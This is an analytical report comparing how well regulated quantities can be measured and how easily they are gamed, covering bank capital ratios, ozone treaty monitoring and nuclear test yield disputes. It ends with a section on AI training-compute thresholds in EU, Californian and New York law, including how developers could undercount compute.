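One reason for the largest banks to lower their year-end figures is that regulators use them to score each bank's importance to the financial system, and banks with higher scores need more extra capital. The requirement rises in steps of at least half a percentage point, so a bank just above a threshold can save a lot of capital by reducing its score slightly. The score is also relative to other banks, so a bank that does nothing will score higher if its rivals shrink. Even a reluctant bank therefore has a reason to join in.

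### The leverage ratio, the output floor and averaging

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee added a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent. Under this rule, the bank in the example needs equity of at least 3, regardless of its models' results. The leverage ratio makes no difference while the risk-weighted rule requires more, as it does both before the model change (4) and after it (3.2). But if another model change cut the bank's risk-weighted assets to 30, the risk-weighted rule would require only 2.4, and the leverage ratio would become the stricter rule.

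The drawback is that this ratio does not depend on which kinds of assets a bank owns. If the bank lends its 25 of cash to companies, its leverage ratio stays at 5 per cent, but its risk-weighted assets by the standard weights rise from 50 to 75, and its capital ratio falls from 10 to 6.7 per cent, below the minimum. If the leverage ratio were the only rule, the bank could take on this extra risk without adding capital.

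The *output floor*, which the committee agreed in 2017, limits how much a bank can gain from its models. Risk-weighted assets may not be less than 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give:

*floor = 0.725 × 50 = 36.25*

The model change from 50 to 40 stays above the floor, so the bank keeps its improved ratio of 12.5 per cent. Without the floor, a further cut to 30 would have raised the ratio to 16.7 per cent, but the bank has to use 36.25, which gives 13.8 per cent. The floor therefore allows any reduction up to 27.5 per cent, whether or not the safety of the bank's loans justifies it. It also raises requirements for a bank whose loans really are very safe, which gives the bank less reason to keep them safe.

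A floor works only if banks cannot calculate it with their own models. In its exercise with 17 banks, the Basel Committee found that for one complex type of portfolio, the floor varied more than any other figure because banks had modelled it themselves.

Countries have been slow to adopt the final package. The European Union has applied most of it since January 2025, but postponed the new rules for trading to 2027. Its output floor started at 50 per cent, is 55 per cent in 2026 and reaches 72.5 per cent in 2030, with some temporary exceptions after that. In the example, the 2026 floor would be 27.5, too low to affect even the model that gives 30. Britain's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, after several delays. American regulators published a proposal in 2023, but banks fiercely opposed it, and in 2024 the regulators announced that they would rewrite it. The largest American banks already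 have to calculate their ratios twice, once with models and once with standard weights, and the lower ratio counts.

Against shrinking at reporting dates, the remedy is to average. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 all year, except for the last ten days of December, when it has 90:

| What the bank reports | Assets |
|---|---|
| Year-end figure | 90.0 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 97.5 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 99.2 |
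| Daily average | 99.7 |

A bank could lower an average of quarter-end figures by shrinking at the end of each quarter, but to lower a daily average by much it would have to stay smaller for much of the year. In March 2024 the Basel Committee called window-dressing unacceptable and proposed calculating the largest banks' scores from yearly averages, preferably of daily data. Banks would have to collect and check far more figures. Three financial industry trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, urged the committee to avoid daily and monthly averages. They have an interest in the outcome, but they are right that some assets hardly trade, so banks can't value them meaningfully every day or sell them for a week in December to lower their scores.

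### Simple and risk-sensitive rules

The best-known case for simple rules is *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England. A dog can catch a frisbee without solving equations of motion, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators may also do better with a rule of thumb when the system is complex and past data are scarce. A bank's models may need thousands of estimates based on a few decades of history, which may not include a serious crisis. Among about 100 large banks, they found that leverage ratios from before the 2008 financial crisis distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived better than risk-weighted ratios did.

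This argument is partly statistical and would hold even if every bank were honest. Gaming is a second argument, because each estimate also gives a bank a chance to skew the result in its favour. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules for that reason.

Other evidence is less one-sided. An earlier version of Mariathasan and Merrouche's *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights: evidence from 2007-10* found that, for banks under Basel II, the leverage ratio predicted failure more reliably when the risk of a crisis was high, while the risk-weighted ratio was better when that risk was low. Capital rules exist largely for crises, so this favours the leverage ratio, but it also shows that risk weights contain real information.

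Colliard (2015) goes further and argues that ratios without risk weights can be counter-productive. In Colliard's theoretical model, banks hide what they know about their risks, and such ratios give them no reason to reveal it. Penalising banks that report low risk and then suffer unusually large losses would work better. Regulators already do this for trading by making banks apply a higher safety factor if their losses exceed their value at risk too often. But Sizova (2022), in *Banks Next Top Model*, collected data on how banks revised their trading models and found that these penalties were too weak to deter misreporting.

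Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether supervisors can make honest reporting profitable for banks. Colliard's remedy also works better for trading, which produces results every day, than for loans to sound companies, where a bank may wait years for enough defaults to judge its estimates. Until someone solves that problem, using both ratios seems sensible to me, because lowering risk weights does not improve a bank's leverage ratio, and swapping cash for risky loans worsens its risk-weighted ratio.

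### Measurability, manipulability and consensus in bank capital

Anyone can work out a rough leverage ratio from a bank's published accounts in a few minutes. But the ratio depends on honest accounts, and small errors matter. If the loans and other assets in the example are worth 98 instead of 100, equity is 3 instead of 5, so a 2 per cent error has hidden the loss of 40 per cent of the bank's equity.

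Risk-weighted assets are much harder to check, because they rest on predictions. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 borrowers and estimates that 0.5 per cent of them, or five, will default in a year, but eight do. Even if the estimate is right and defaults are independent, eight or more will happen in about 13 per cent of years. A recession also hits many borrowers at once, so a bad year is even weaker evidence that the estimate was wrong. A borrower's default risk can't be measured directly with anything like NOAA's flasks or the IAEA's swipe samples. The closest substitutes are other banks' estimates for the same borrower, the interest rate the bank charges, and the defaults themselves, which may come too late to ask for more capital.

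A bank can therefore change its risk-weighted ratio substantially without changing its loans, and supervisors who have approved the model may find nothing to object to. Rules that let AI companies classify their own use of computing power would create a similar problem. A bank has less room to manipulate its leverage ratio, and that room comes mainly from timing and the valuation of its assets.

Experts from all the member countries agree on how to calculate both ratios but not on how risky a given borrower is, and not all of that disagreement is gaming. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, found that American loans carried higher interest rates when banks' default estimates differed more, even after allowing for the borrower's measured risk. The estimates differed because of the banks' credit models, incentives or private information. Lenders seem to treat the disagreement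 as a risk in itself. The experts also disagree about which ratio is the better guide to a bank's safety, so the Basel rules require banks to meet both.

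## Why some measures held up better than others

The other three measures are as uneven as the bank capital ratios:

| Controlled quantity | Measurability | Manipulability | Scientific consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of ozone-depleting chemicals | Poor for one country's production, very good for global emissions of long-lived gases | Reports are easy to falsify, air samples are not | Strong on methods and on the weight of each chemical, weaker on the cause of the HFC-23 gap |
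| Nuclear material diverted to weapons | Very good with access, except at large reprocessing plants, and very poor without it | Hard for declared material, easier by leaving material out or keeping inspectors away | Strong on how to measure, weaker on how much should cause alarm |
| National greenhouse gas emissions | Good for fossil carbon dioxide, poor for methane, very poor for land | Easy within the rules, through emission factors, formulas and land boundaries | Strong on the arithmetic, weak on land |
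| Bank capital ratios | Quick for the leverage ratio, slow and uncertain for risk weights | Easy for risk weights, harder for the leverage ratio | Strong on the formulas, weak on borrowers' risk and on which ratio is the better guide |

Most of the best results in the table are for quantities that the treaties do not directly limit. The Montreal Protocol limits production, but scientists found the hidden CFC-11 by measuring emissions. The NPT forbids diversion, but inspectors can measure enrichment almost perfectly. These treaties worked partly because they limited something measurable, and partly because outsiders could compare it with a second quantity that the regulated party could not easily alter.

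### Six possible explanations

The best-supported explanation is that some activities leave a physical trace that outsiders can detect, as CFC-11 did. But the trace also has to help show whether a rule was broken. HFC-23 leaves an equally clear trace, yet scientists still cannot tell whether anyone has violated a rule. A trace is also much less useful if the party being monitored can stop it. Ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, but Yahav and colleagues note that vessels evading sanctions or fishing rules switch them off.

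Measures also seem to hold up better when the measured party doesn't do the measuring. German banks estimated lower risks where the estimates determined how much capital they had to hold, whereas the IAEA can weigh uranium itself. But governments calculate their own fossil carbon dioxide emissions, and the figures are usually fairly accurate because others also keep records of the fuel. An outside measurer may therefore matter less than a second record kept by someone with different interests.

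Having few producers makes inspection affordable, which helps with uranium enrichment. It does not stop the producers from gaming a rule, as the four Russian carbon-credit projects showed, and it means each false report distorts the total more.

The four cases suggest that a measure doesn't hold up better just because the quantity it controls causes the harm directly. Greenhouse gas emissions cause warming directly, but they are among the hardest quantities to verify. Inspectors can measure stored enriched uranium very well, even though it harms nobody in storage. Controlling the direct cause of harm protects against a different failure, in which everyone complies and the harm continues. This can happen with leverage ratios, because a bank that swaps cash for risky loans keeps the same ratio but is more likely to fail.

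Slow technological change helped the nuclear rules, which still use significant quantities set in 1977. Banks could devise new models and transactions faster than regulators could assess them. The ozone treaty held up despite considerable change because its parties could add new chemicals to it, as they did with HFCs in 2016. New technology can also improve the checks, as swipe samples did for enrichment and satellites for methane.

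The last possible explanation is agreement on conversion factors, the numbers that turn what someone measured into what the rule limits. Governments accept the ozone-depleting potential of each chemical, so they do not argue about how to add up their tonnes. But agreement does not make a factor correct, and governments also accepted a leak rate for feedstock that proved far too low. For nuclear tests, by contrast, scientists had a good estimate of the conversion factor years before the US government would use it.

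### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. From 1976 both governments said they were observing the limit, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Seismometers around the world detect any explosion of that size, so neither side could hide a test, and the dispute was over how large the tests were.

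Seismometers record the movement of the ground, and analysts have to convert this into explosive energy. They first calculate a magnitude from the P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and usually arrive first:

*magnitude = log (wave amplitude ÷ wave period) + correction for distance*

They then read the yield from a line fitted to past explosions of known size. The line differs from place to place. Beneath the American test site in Nevada, hot rock absorbs much of the wave's energy, while the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets it through. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives the lines for both sites, with W as the yield in kilotons:

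*Nevada: magnitude = 0.86 × log W + 3.87*

*Kazakhstan: magnitude = 0.77 × log W + 4.45*

A test of exactly 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan therefore has a magnitude of 6.13. The same test in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.74. An analyst who applied the Nevada line to the Soviet test would calculate:

*log W = (6.13 − 3.87) ÷ 0.86 = 2.62, so W = about 420 kilotons*

A legal test would look almost three times too large. (The figure of 420 is approximate, since the Nevada line comes from tests below 150 kilotons.)

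American scientists had already seen this problem in a US test. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, and that the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. Even so, when the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow.

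In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that a correction was needed, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating the power of a Soviet test. That precaution is sensible when assessing an enemy's weapons, but it produces false accusations when checking compliance with a treaty.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a formula that shows how much depended on the correction:

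*log W = 1.25 × (magnitude − correction) − 4.95*

The largest Soviet tests in the years after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2, which gives these yields:

| Correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20, the official value from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35, a low independent estimate for Kazakhstan | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's preferred value | 175 kilotons |

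Each extra tenth of a unit of correction lowers the yield estimate by a quarter. The estimated total for all Soviet underground tests was 59 megatons without a correction and 19 megatons with Evernden and Marsh's corrections.

Seismologists could check the correction against surface waves, which explosions also produce and which the hot rock under Nevada hardly affects. For 33 Soviet tests, the yields estimated from uncorrected P-waves were three to four times those estimated from surface waves. The two sets of estimates matched when Evernden and Marsh used a correction of about 0.35 for the Soviet Arctic site and 0.45 for Kazakhstan. The estimates still disagreed with the official correction of 0.20 applied.

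The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued, by contrast, that the Carter administration had adopted the correction instead of confronting Moscow, and had thereby made tests of around 300 kilotons legal. The timing looked convenient, but the Alaskan test and the surface waves are both strong evidence that the correction was justified, and even too small.

Even with the best correction, the estimated yields of a few Soviet tests were slightly above the 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink and Paine argue that these estimates were all within the scatter expected if no test exceeded the limit. The treaty's accompanying documents also allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The seismic record is therefore consistent with Soviet compliance, though it cannot show that every test was legal.

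### Random error and the joint experiments of 1988

From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Officials also told Congress that the method was accurate only to within a factor of two, so a test they estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But if random error were the only problem, a 300-kiloton test would register as 150 or less at most one time in 40.

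A country that cheats also cannot choose whether the error makes a test look larger or smaller. Under the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would register as 150 kilotons or less about one time in five. The chance that three such tests would all register that low is less than one in a hundred. Combining estimates from independent kinds of seismic wave reduces random error further. If each estimate is accurate to a factor of two, two combined are accurate to a factor of 1.6, and three to a factor of 1.5.

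Averaging does not remove a bias that affects every reading in the same way, as with the badly calibrated instrument at a plutonium plant. To correct such a bias, the two countries needed explosions whose yields both accepted. The treaty required each side to hand over the yields of two tests for every geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The United States did not ratify, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, and so it did not receive the data that would have improved the measurements. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

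Later that year each country measured a test at the other's site. The Reagan administration favoured a method that uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable at a speed that indicates the yield. One source of error is the distance between the cable and the explosion. For a test near the limit, misjudging it by one metre changes the result by about 50 kilotons.

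At the test in Nevada, the cables reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. American officials said the test had clearly been below it, and they may well have been right, because the method was accurate only to within about 30 per cent. Distant Soviet seismometers gave a yield of 140 kilotons. The United States was now relying on the argument about measurement error that it had rejected about Soviet tests.

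In its February 1990 report, the US government no longer called violations "likely", and the treaty was ratified that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of the joint experiments for this. Van der Vink and Paine put more weight on politics. They argue that the dispute was about whether to restrict testing at all, and that the agencies judging whether a treaty was verifiable opposed further restrictions. Both favoured a complete test ban, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned for one. But their account explains why the dispute outlasted the scientific uncertainty by so many years.

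The measurer in this case was entirely separate from the party it measured, yet its figures were still biased. Agreement among scientists was not enough either, because the government chose which correction to use. The treaty lacked a calibration that both governments had accepted before anyone made an accusation.

### Commitments that were easy to keep

How well a measure holds up also depends on how much anyone wants to cheat. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with their treaties, even with little enforcement, but they argue that this is because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

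A treaty's *depth of cooperation* is the extent to which it makes a state depart from what it would otherwise have done. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

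The test ban fits this argument well. The US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 after learning that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Both countries then had almost two years before the limit took effect, and the United States used that time to test warheads with roughly two to seven times the permitted yield. More accurate missiles and better ways to extrapolate from small tests later made large tests less important.

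Downs and colleagues put the early Montreal Protocol in the same group. They cite research finding that the protocol mostly recorded cuts producers were already willing to make, and note that most of the fall in CFC emissions came before ratification. A related explanation is that producers had substitutes to sell, so they lost little by giving up CFCs.

Both explanations are plausible for the early years, but neither accounts for what followed. The protocol later required an end to CFC production, and after 2012 someone found it worthwhile to make CFC-11 despite the substitutes, yet outsiders still detected it. The HFC-23 gap also arose even though the gas is cheap to destroy.

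The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, shows what can happen under a deeper commitment. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement up to that time and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers limited to 33,000 tons weighed closer to 36,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent over its announced size. A ship's weight is a simple, well-understood physical quantity, but the builders supplied the figures.

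This argument explains compliance better than it explains measurement. The Paris Agreement is undemanding, since each country chooses its own target, yet many of the reported numbers are still poor. A good record also doesn't show that a measure resists gaming if nobody has tried hard to game it. Most countries do not want a nuclear bomb, so not diverting uranium is easy for them, and their clean records are weak evidence of how well inspections would work against a determined cheat. Iraq and North Korea are more informative because both had a strong reason to cheat.

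### Treaties that were possible to verify

Surviving treaties may also make verification look more effective than it was, because governments avoided subjects they could not verify. In 1963, for example, the two sides disagreed about whether to allow three or seven inspections, how to carry them out, and how to word the treaty. Daley adds that inspections offered opportunities for spying as well as reassurance. The treaty the two sides signed left out underground tests, so its later success does not show how well inspections would have worked.

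*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a general theory from the problem of spying. An arms control deal needs enough access to detect cheating, but the same access may reveal military weaknesses.

Invented numbers show how their model works. Suppose that a country which cheats has a 10 per cent chance of completing a new weapon in a given period. Success would be worth 50 to it and the attempt costs 1, so cheating is worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. Keeping the deal is worth 10. The country loses this if the weapon works, because everyone then learns of it, or if the other side detects a failed attempt:

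| | Satellites and spies only | With inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a failed attempt | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of losing the deal | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 |
| Expected loss from cheating | 2.8 | 6.4 |

Without inspectors, the expected loss of 2.8 is too small to deter cheating. Inspectors raise the expected loss enough to deter it, but if they also learn where the country's defences are weak, the other side may gain more by breaking the deal and attacking. In some cases, any access that reveals enough to one side would be unsafe for the other, so no deal is possible.

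Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after 1991, in Europe between the world wars and in the Cold War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Iran's recent fear that inspection data would help its enemies choose targets also fits the theory.

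The theory also suggests why the ozone check met so little resistance at first. An independent check is easier to accept if it reveals little besides the quantity being checked, and air samples from Hawaii reveal how much CFC-11 the world emits but almost nothing about any country's defences.

However, governments do sign agreements they cannot verify well. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, reports scores from 0 to 100 for the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements. A two-day workshop at Uppsala University produced the scores in April 2026. They combine six features, with the most weight on the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access.

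| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (strategic nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (strategic nuclear weapons) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 53.74 |
| Iran's 2015 nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 |

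Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the Biological Weapons Convention is a clear exception. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the differences better than danger does. American and Soviet negotiators had equal reason and equal power to demand strict checks from each other. This balance cannot be the whole explanation, because the Iran deal ranked fourth even though only Iran was inspected.

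The team chose the weights, and the scores measure what a treaty says, not whether anyone complied or whether it lasted. The Iran deal scored high, but the United States later left it. Yahav and colleagues point out that the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean tests, yet the treaty has never entered into force. Good measurement makes some agreements possible, but governments may still not want them. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by Panda with James McKeon, concludes that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been political.

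### Questions for a new measure

Negotiators who are considering a new quantity, whatever it measures, can ask:

- If the regulated party stopped reporting tomorrow, what could others still measure? Would they have the answer before the harm became serious?
- What is the cheapest way to improve the number without changing anything that matters, and would an independent check reveal it?
- Can the regulated party choose between methods after seeing which gives the better result?
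- Have rival parties tested the conversion from measurement to controlled quantity on a shared example, and agreed in advance how to treat the remaining error?
- What does the definition leave out, and how large could the excluded part become?
- What else would an inspector learn, and could the regulated party safely reveal it?
- Has anyone with a strong reason to cheat tried to do so, and how long did it take others to find out?

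## Training compute as a legal threshold

Most laws and proposals that single out advanced AI models start from *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, usually an addition or a multiplication. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run text through the model in pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one, and adjust the parameters to improve the model's predictions of the next token.

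For many language models, two figures are enough to estimate the total:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

For each parameter and token, making the prediction takes about two operations, and working out the adjustment takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

*6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the 10²⁵ threshold in European law. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should include only that fraction.

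A developer can also start from the hardware:

*training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved*

The H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. If 4,000 of them run for 46 days at 40 per cent of that speed, the total is again about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Thresholds in force and proposed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold, at 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office (*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, Institute for Law & AI). Three other laws now use similar thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, sets much lower thresholds in an example treaty and explains its reasoning in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds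 in our example international AI agreement*.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notifying the European Commission, testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Publishing safety information and reporting serious incidents, with more duties for the largest companies |
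| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties for large developers, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| MIRI's example treaty | 10²² | Declaration, advance approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's example treaty | 10²⁴ | Prohibition |

None of the three laws bans a model for exceeding its threshold. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer can try to rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to the model's safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

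The EU threshold dates from 2023, and many governments and experts want to change it. France and Germany have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supports a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026. It had not committed to a change by April, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Amendments to the act in July postponed other rules, and the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change to the threshold.

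Treaty proposals disagree far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight. Four of them give numbers, and their thresholds for an outright ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. The American options in the talks that led to the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests differed by a factor of two.

### What counts towards the total

Developers do much more computing than the main training run, known as pre-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, use reinforcement learning (which rewards it for successful attempts), generate artificial training text, and run experiments that fail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell them which of these to include:

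| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| All computing that directly adjusts the parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating artificial text that is not public, including text the developer discards | Generating artificial text that anyone can access |
| Training any models that the developer merges into the final one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach the final one |
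| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |

Under the guidelines, a developer must generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines exclude compute for research that helped only by teaching the developer's staff something.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of, so including it would barely change the total. Including it would also be impractical, because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

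Models that reason at length before answering weakened this case, because developers train them with a lot of reinforcement learning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in February 2025 that the EU threshold might miss the real source of these models' capabilities unless regulators interpreted "cumulative compute" quite broadly. The Commission's guidelines adopted such an interpretation five months later. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research service co-authored by Heim, also recommended counting all compute that directly adjusts the parameters, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and MIRI proposes a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training after the main run.

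Even with guidelines, developers have to make judgments. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware formula. During each stage of reinforcement learning, 32 extra chips ran another model that graded the answers, and the developers counted those chips. The Commission's list does not mention running a grader, but it excludes the computing used to train one, so a developer has to separate the two.

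The guidelines also allow an error of 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer who honestly reports 9.0 × 10²⁴ may have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. This matters less than it would for a treaty limit on warheads, because the EU's threshold only decides which models get more attention.

### Who can check the figure

Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, which is an advantage over any test of the finished model. The EU relies on this when it requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

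Outsiders know much less about a model's training compute than its developer does. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can count them, but the number of training tokens may remain secret. The computing operations leave no trace comparable to CFC-11, which can be measured in the air over Hawaii. The compute figure is therefore the developer's own declaration, and checking it independently requires records from whoever owned the chips.

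Erben and colleagues distinguish verifying a declared compute figure from showing that no training run went undeclared. The IAEA calls these problems correctness and completeness. An inspector can check a declared figure by comparing the estimate from parameters and tokens with the estimate from hardware. To address undeclared runs, the researchers consider protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large groups of chips.

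Suppose a developer declares 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a cloud company's records show that it rented 8,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would have performed about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the declared amount. The difference might be failed experiments and safety tests, which do not count, or a second training run. As with HFC-23, the inspector would have found a large gap but no proof of a breach. Excluding experiments is fair to developers, but it makes the best available check much weaker.

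Heim and Koessler note that a cloud company can verify how much computing a customer used without seeing proprietary details. The cloud company's record would be a second record from a party whose interests differ from the developer's, like a trading partner's record of coal shipments. This second record is not available when a developer owns its data centre.

### Dividing lines that can move the number

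Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is hard to game because a developer who uses less of it generally gets a less capable model. The argument is strong when the training method stays the same. A developer who halves a training run to escape regulation has made a real change, as a chemical company does when it halves its output.

The argument is weaker close to the threshold. Cutting a planned run from 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP would reduce the model's capability only slightly, but it would remove the presumption of systemic risk. The argument also does not cover changes in what the developer counts. An employee of the developer usually decides whether an early run was an experiment or a stage of training. The guidelines let developers choose their method of estimation too, much like the American landfills that chose between two formulas. But EU developers have to document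 their method and assumptions, and the Commission can now fine them for breaking the rules.

Developers can also build on a model that someone has already trained, or use more compute when running a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four such techniques for reaching frontier capabilities below a threshold. These techniques are also ordinary ways to save money, so a regulator would struggle to show that a developer had used them to avoid the rules.

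Modified models raise the same problem. Under the draft guidelines, a company that modified another developer's model took on the systemic-risk duties only if the modification used more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Office assumed that no existing modification was that large, according to Out-Law News. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. With such improvements, the 70-billion-parameter model could perform like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

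There is little public evidence of anyone gaming these thresholds, but developers have had little reason to try. Crossing the EU threshold brings tests and paperwork. Under MIRI's proposal, a developer would have to abandon the model, so the temptation to game the threshold would be much greater. A good record in Europe would therefore be weak evidence that a treaty limit would resist gaming.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

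Researchers keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance by improving the model's design, the training method or the data. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites an estimate that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and adds that more recent data suggest a much faster trend.

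If the threefold rate had held since late 2023, a capability that then took 10²⁵ FLOP would take only a twenty-seventh as much three years later:

*10²⁵ ÷ 3³ = 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP*

At the slower rate, the figure is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and at a hypothetical rate of fivefold a year it is 8 × 10²² FLOP. A threshold meant to catch every model at least as capable as the best models of 2023 would therefore have to be far below 10²⁵ FLOP by now. MIRI does not consider today's models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it allows for this by proposing a limit below the training compute of models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

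When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If that growth had continued, a threshold meant to cover only the leading models would have had to rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶ over the same three years. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,700.

The dispute over the EU threshold is therefore partly about its purpose. The AI Act defines the capabilities it covers by comparison with "the most advanced models", and the Commission says this level is not fixed. That supports raising the threshold, as France and Germany want. But anyone worried about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, has a reason to lower the threshold, because that ability remains dangerous after better models appear.

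*Distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs, creates a further gap between compute and capability. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and uses it to write a trillion tokens of private text. It then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens that include this text:

| Stage | FLOP | Counts towards the smaller model? |
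|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Writing the text | 0.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Training the smaller model | 0.42 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The smaller model's official total is 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the threshold, although the computing behind it comes to 5 × 10²⁵. The reason for the exclusion is that a company that learns from someone else's model may not know how much computing went into it. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

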